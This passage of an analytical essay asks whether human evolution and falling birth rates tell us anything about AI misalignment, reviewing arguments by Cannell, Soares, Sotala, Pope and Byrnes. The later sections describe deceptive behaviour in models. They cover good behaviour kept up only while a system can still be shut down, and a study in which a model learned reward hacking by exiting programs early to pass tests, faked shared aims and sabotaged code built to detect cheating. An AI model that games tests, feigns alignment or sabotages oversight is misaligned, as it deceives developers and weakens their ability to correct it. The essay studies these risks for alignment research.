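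This process could partly explain why so many Amish children stay, since the people most inclined to leave have been leaving for generations. It works only if the tendency to stay passes from parents to children. A change that makes leaving easier for everyone, such as better-paid jobs outside the community, could still outweigh it.

Jeff Kaufman argues in *Perpetually Declining Population?* that selection on genes could also be happening where surveys can't detect it. People differ in how strongly they want children, and he thinks some of this difference is biological and matters much more now that contraception is reliable. Every group that Geruso and Spears consider is large enough to include people with both weak and strong desires for children. The share of people with strong desires could therefore be rising in every group while the group's average fertility falls for other reasons.

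Kaufman calls this a prediction and lists ways it could be wrong. Biology might have little influence on family size, or it might lead people to want one child but not several. A few dozen generations might also be too few. The twin studies are evidence that biology does influence family size, but the lower estimates of heritability from DNA leave open the possibility that the change would be too slow to prevent a large fall in population. When the average is well below two births per woman, a desire strong enough only for a first child would help, but it couldn't bring the birth rate back to replacement by itself.

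Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more sceptical. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he points out that selection didn't visibly reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fall in fertility over the past few centuries. He finds it suspicious that people expect selection to become strong enough just now. He accepts that it might, and thinks a recovery would be good, but doubts a recovery would solve what he sees as the deeper problem, that cultures drift towards harmful norms. Even if the Amish or the ultra-Orthodox replaced everyone else, he would expect their culture to drift too, unless they limited change better than other people have.

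His ancient examples are weak, because nobody has reliable birth rates for Greece or Rome, and wars and epidemics killed many people there. The modern decline is a better example. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about eight generations ago, and are still below replacement. But child deaths were also falling for much of that time, so French couples could have smaller families and still replace themselves. The pill has existed for only two or three generations, so selection has had little time to act on how people use it.

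Lionel Page, who made the 2019 forecast with Jason Collins, replied to Hanson in the comments. He agreed that it was fair to ask whether birth rates would rise above replacement. He also challenged anyone who predicts a long decline to explain how culture could keep cancelling the effect of heritability, which accumulates over time.

Part of the answer is that culture can change fertility much faster than selection can. World fertility fell from about 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now, which is roughly 1.5 births per generation. Even under the most optimistic assumptions in the previous section, selection would raise it by only 0.3 per generation. But fertility can't fall below zero, so culture can't keep lowering it at that pace for long, whereas selection can continue for as long as people differ in ways that their children inherit. If new lifestyles that lower fertility stopped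 appearing, selection would probably outweigh the effect of culture eventually. If they kept appearing, and each appealed to different people, much of the resistance that had evolved to the old ones wouldn't work against the next.

### What would a recovery prove?

A recovery in birth rates would support the fourth premise of the argument from human numbers, that human abundance will last. It might also show that human motives serve fitness, depending on why birth rates rose.

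Suppose housing became cheap, parents could work shorter hours, and people of every background responded by having three children instead of one. Their dispositions would be the same as before, but their circumstances would now let them act on a desire for children they already had. This would be good evidence that the desire is still strong, though not that it leads people to have as many children as they could raise.

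In a recovery through replacement, average fertility rises because the most fertile families and communities become a larger share of the population. If ultra-Orthodox women's share of Jewish mothers in Israel rose by ten percentage points, the average would rise by about 0.4 births even if no woman had more children than before. That rise would not show that the typical family wanted more children. To tell the two kinds of recovery apart, demographers would need to check whether fertility had also risen within families and communities.

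Rats show how a population can recover through replacement. Farmers began using the poison warfarin against them in the early 1950s, and within about ten years resistant rats were spreading on some British farms. The new populations did well because they descended from the few rats that could survive the poison, so their success doesn't show that warfarin was harmless to the others. Similarly, if most people today leave few descendants and a minority with different dispositions repopulates the world, the recovery will mean that human motives were mismatched to modern life and that selection corrected the mismatch.

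Cannell predicted this kind of correction when he said that genes for wanting descendants would spread if other drives failed too often. A recovery driven by those genes would support his view that humans succeed as a species. It would also support his critics' view that the motives of people alive now serve fitness poorly, because selection would be replacing those motives.

If the Amish or the ultra-Orthodox restored population growth, there might not be much genetic change. Someone who leaves the Amish keeps the same genes and evolved drives. If they then have two children instead of six, the difference comes from the community's rules and expectations, and from the help it gives to parents. People with the same drives can evidently have six children in one culture and one in another, so the drives don't reliably produce large families on their own.

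Selection favours any inherited trait that goes with having more children under the conditions of the time, whether or not it makes people care about leaving descendants. Such a trait could be a love of babies, carelessness with contraception, a dislike of long study or a willingness to obey religious rules. In Britain and the United States, the alleles now spreading include some linked to ADHD and smoking, which have no obvious connection with wanting a family. Most of these traits would be new proxy motivations or would make the old ones more effective. A further change in technology or culture could stop them from leading to children too.

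## What does the human record imply for training AI systems?

Natural selection favoured fitness but produced people who pursue other goals. This is weak evidence about how far an AI system's goals will depart from what its developers intend, because AI training is very different from natural selection. The size of the human population adds very little to that evidence.

### Matching the terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions. Developers give it tasks, score its attempts, and run an algorithm that changes the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule for scoring is the training objective. Later they release the model for people to use, a stage they call deployment. Writers who compare this with human evolution usually match the terms like this:

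| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm |
| Fitness | The score on the training objective |
| Proxy motivations | Whatever the model learns to pursue |
| Ancestral conditions | The training tasks |
| Modern conditions | Deployment |

The table has no row for what the developers want, because nothing in natural selection corresponds to it. A company might want a model to write software that works, but score each attempt by whether it passes certain tests. Software that doesn't work may then score well, and the model may also learn to pursue something other than the score. Human evolution can illustrate only the second problem, a gap between the score and what a mind comes to pursue.

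The comparison also depends on how we measure human success. An allele's share of the gene pool resembles a score on the training objective, since both depend on comparison with alternatives. Many developers train language models, which are AI systems that write text, by having the model answer the same question several times. If answer $i$ scores $r_i$, and the whole group of answers has an average score of $\bar{r}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the answer's advantage is

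$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Doubling every score doubles $r_i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$, so the advantage stays the same, just as an allele's share stays the same when everyone has twice as many offspring.

The size of the human population more closely resembles how widely a system spreads, such as how many people use it, and the formula doesn't include that number. A system might spread because it is cheap, or because its maker already sells software to most offices. Competition could even favour systems that behave badly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competitive pressure among companies and armed forces will probably give the most successful AI agents undesirable traits.

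### Cannell's reading

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Cannell, compares natural selection to the whole technology economy together with the AI research industry, and fitness to how well the outcome serves humanity. Human extinction would score zero. People fear that this process will produce a powerful AI system with other goals that causes human extinction.

Cannell answers that human intelligence was also a runaway gain in capability, and that human fitness, measured by population, rose enormously. If AI development went equally well, he writes, it would be the "positive singularity of our wildest dreams". On this reading, a highly capable mind need not work against what it was selected for.

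The human case does show that this is possible, since our ancestors became far more capable than any other animal and our species hasn't died out. But Cannell needs more than survival to conclude that AI could fulfill our wildest dreams. His argument requires a large human population to be the counterpart of an AI system that serves people well, and the two differ in an important way.

### Expansion serves almost any goal

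As one reader told Katja Grace, surviving and expanding help with almost any goal, so AI researchers call them convergent instrumental goals. The reader would be much more optimistic about AI if developers only needed a system to pursue one of these goals.

Some invented figures show how little expansion can reveal about motives. Suppose that an intelligent species that wants descendants has a 90% chance of becoming numerous. A species that mostly wants other things has an 80% chance, because it also needs food, medicine and workers. If we start out thinking that a species is equally likely to be of either type, then learning that it is numerous raises the probability that it wants descendants to only

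$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 53\%$$

Suppose we learn instead that the species' members raise nearly as many children as they can. If 90% of species that want descendants do this, and only 10% of the others do, the probability that this species wants descendants rises from 50% to 90%. Humans are numerous, but most have far fewer children than they could raise.

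Population size is probably better evidence than power alone that a species' evolved motivations still serve fitness, because a species can't become numerous without births. A species with no interest in children might still become powerful by building machines to do its work. The number of AI systems doesn't depend on births, since anyone with a system's files and enough computers can copy it.

An AI system that ran on millions of computers, earned money and prevented people from deleting it would count as successful by a measure like Cannell's. Almost any goal would give it a reason to do these things, but far fewer would give it a lasting reason to look after its users or let its developers shut it down. Its developers therefore couldn't infer from its success that it was serving them.

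Good behaviour during training can be ambiguous evidence of a system's goals for the same reason. As long as developers can switch the system off or retrain it, pleasing them is useful for almost any goal it might have.

### Soares's reading

Soares can accept that humans are a successful species. He says that people trade fitness off against other things they value. He also argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

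The birth figures roughly illustrate his point. The average woman has one surviving daughter but could have more than four, so people achieve less than a quarter of their possible reproduction. Women have about as many surviving daughters as their distant ancestors did, but the number they could have has grown.

Developers who would be satisfied with a powerful AI system that did as much for people as a much weaker one can take comfort from the steady number in the human record, but those who want it to do most of the good it could should pay more attention to the falling fraction. A system pursuing other goals might also use land and energy that people need, which could reduce even the amount of good it did.

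Soares expects more capability to widen the gap further, though some inventions, such as fertility treatment, have narrowed it.

### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023) that the warning starts from a mistaken premise. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a goal that humans could fail to meet.

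His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a pale allele, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed, along with 36 of the second and 8 of the third. The pale allele's share then rises from 60% to

$$\frac{2 \times 36 + 36}{2 \times (36 + 36 + 8)} = 67.5\%$$

The pale allele has higher fitness than the dark one, but only because the breeder prefers pale moths. It would be odd to say the breeder was trying to increase fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting, and that selection can change direction. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and pale ones did better again when the air became cleaner.

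In Sotala's view, selection favoured many traits at different times, including motives that people still have. They want sex and children, and they protect the children they have. Unlike natural selection, AI developers can keep scoring the same thing throughout training. He therefore takes evolution as weak evidence that an AI system trained on human values would keep them as it became more capable.

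He also suggests that small families may not be a break with the past. People have long limited their families through infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have fewer than farmers. Perhaps modern people are weighing the burdens of children as foragers did. But the birth rates don't fit this explanation well, because even Ju/'hoansi women average 4.3 births, about five times as many as women in Thailand.

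One commenter accepted most of Sotala's facts but thought the warning still held. The warning requires only that old drives have different consequences in new conditions, not that humans have acquired new ones. This is especially likely with abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which leave people to work out what to do. For nearly all of history, nobody could have seriously tried to eradicate a disease. Once people understood how diseases spread, the same drives led them to eliminate smallpox. Similarly, an AI system might make people happy only because they can switch it off, and the same goal could lead it to kill them once they can't.

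The commenter also objected to the comparison with a breeder. A breeder could choose a colour at random, and that choice would determine each allele's fitness. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so it makes sense to treat survival and reproduction as closer to what selection favours than any particular colour is.

In response, Sotala accepted that a behaviour can continue after it stops serving the purpose that produced it, so an AI system might depart from its developers' goal in new conditions. But he rejected the stronger claim that human history shows AI systems will do so catastrophically by default. The commenter answered that the warning requires only the claim Sotala accepted. That claim justifies worry, but human history offers no way to estimate how far an AI system would depart from its developers' goal.

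Keeping the objective constant might not help as much as Sotala hopes. Another commenter pointed out that animals can evolve a rule such as "grow long fur if it is cold, and short fur otherwise". In principle, one enormous rule of this kind could define fitness for every environment, but it would be too large for any brain to store. Selection instead produces simpler motives that work in the environments a species encounters. The commenter expects AI training to produce the simplest goal that matches human values on the training tasks.

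In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple case of this with a simulated mouse. They trained it to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. Its behaviour was as consistent as Sotala would expect, and the objective had never changed, but the mouse had learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

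### Is evolution a good model of training?

AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human evolution worked on two levels. Selection shaped brains slowly, and each brain then learned quickly during its owner's lifetime. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection takes a single step. In Pope's account, other animals lose all of that learning when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

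Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training millions of short-lived learners and discarding what each one learned, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for instance if AI systems did AI research, but he expects a less abrupt change that developers could study as it happened.

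Pope also disputes the last two rows of the table. A person born today has been learning from modern life since birth, unlike an ancient forager who moves to a city. Ancient and modern people therefore resemble two models trained separately on different data, rather than one model before and after deployment. For this reason, Pope thinks the difference between ancient and modern people's behaviour reveals little about how a trained model will behave in new conditions.

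Contraception may be a poor example of what happens when an AI system is deployed. But people today still inherit much the same pleasures and fears as their ancestors, and these shape what they learn to want in a changed environment. An AI developer who reuses an old scoring rule to train a system on new tasks could face a similar problem.

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted a reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, which criticises part of his account as misleading about evolutionary history. Pope's claim that other animals pass on information only through their genes is too strong, since young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. If culture isn't unique to humans, it can't by itself explain why only human abilities grew so fast. Pope maintains his position in a comment on *Response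 to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, where he objects to using the human leap as evidence of a coming leap in AI and to using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, reviewed the dispute in January 2025 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review*. He agrees with Pope that human evolution isn't a great analogy, but he doesn't think this removes the danger. His alternative is an invented story that resembles human evolution but has an intelligent designer.

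Byrnes thinks much depends on whether AI systems will learn autonomously. Humans developed science and technology without anyone supplying the answers, partly because they could tell whether ideas fitted together and made sense. An AI system with this ability could go far beyond its training. It could also correct many of its false beliefs by itself, because they would lead to contradictions or failed predictions. But a goal that its developers dislike needn't cause such problems, so the system could become much more capable without its goals getting any closer to theirs.

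### A direct test in a language model

Researchers can also study how trained models behave without relying on an analogy. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They took a language model already trained on a large body of text and taught it some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it further on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. One cheat made a program stop early and send a signal that the testing software counted as a pass.

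The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

This model succeeded by the measure its training algorithm used. But the developers wanted working programs, and their score was a poor measure of that, so a model could score highly while becoming less useful and more dangerous to them. Human evolution has no equivalent failure, because nobody designed fitness to stand for something else.

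The team then gave the model standard safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on tasks where it had to act more independently. Soares's warning would lead us to expect this kind of failure, with good behaviour in familiar conditions and bad behaviour elsewhere. But the researchers had taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so their results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

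Other results from the study give some support to Pope and Sotala. More varied safety training worked better, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The team think the model had come to associate cheating with being malicious, and that permission to cheat weakened the association. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns from the same score, and can test a change by training another model and comparing the two.
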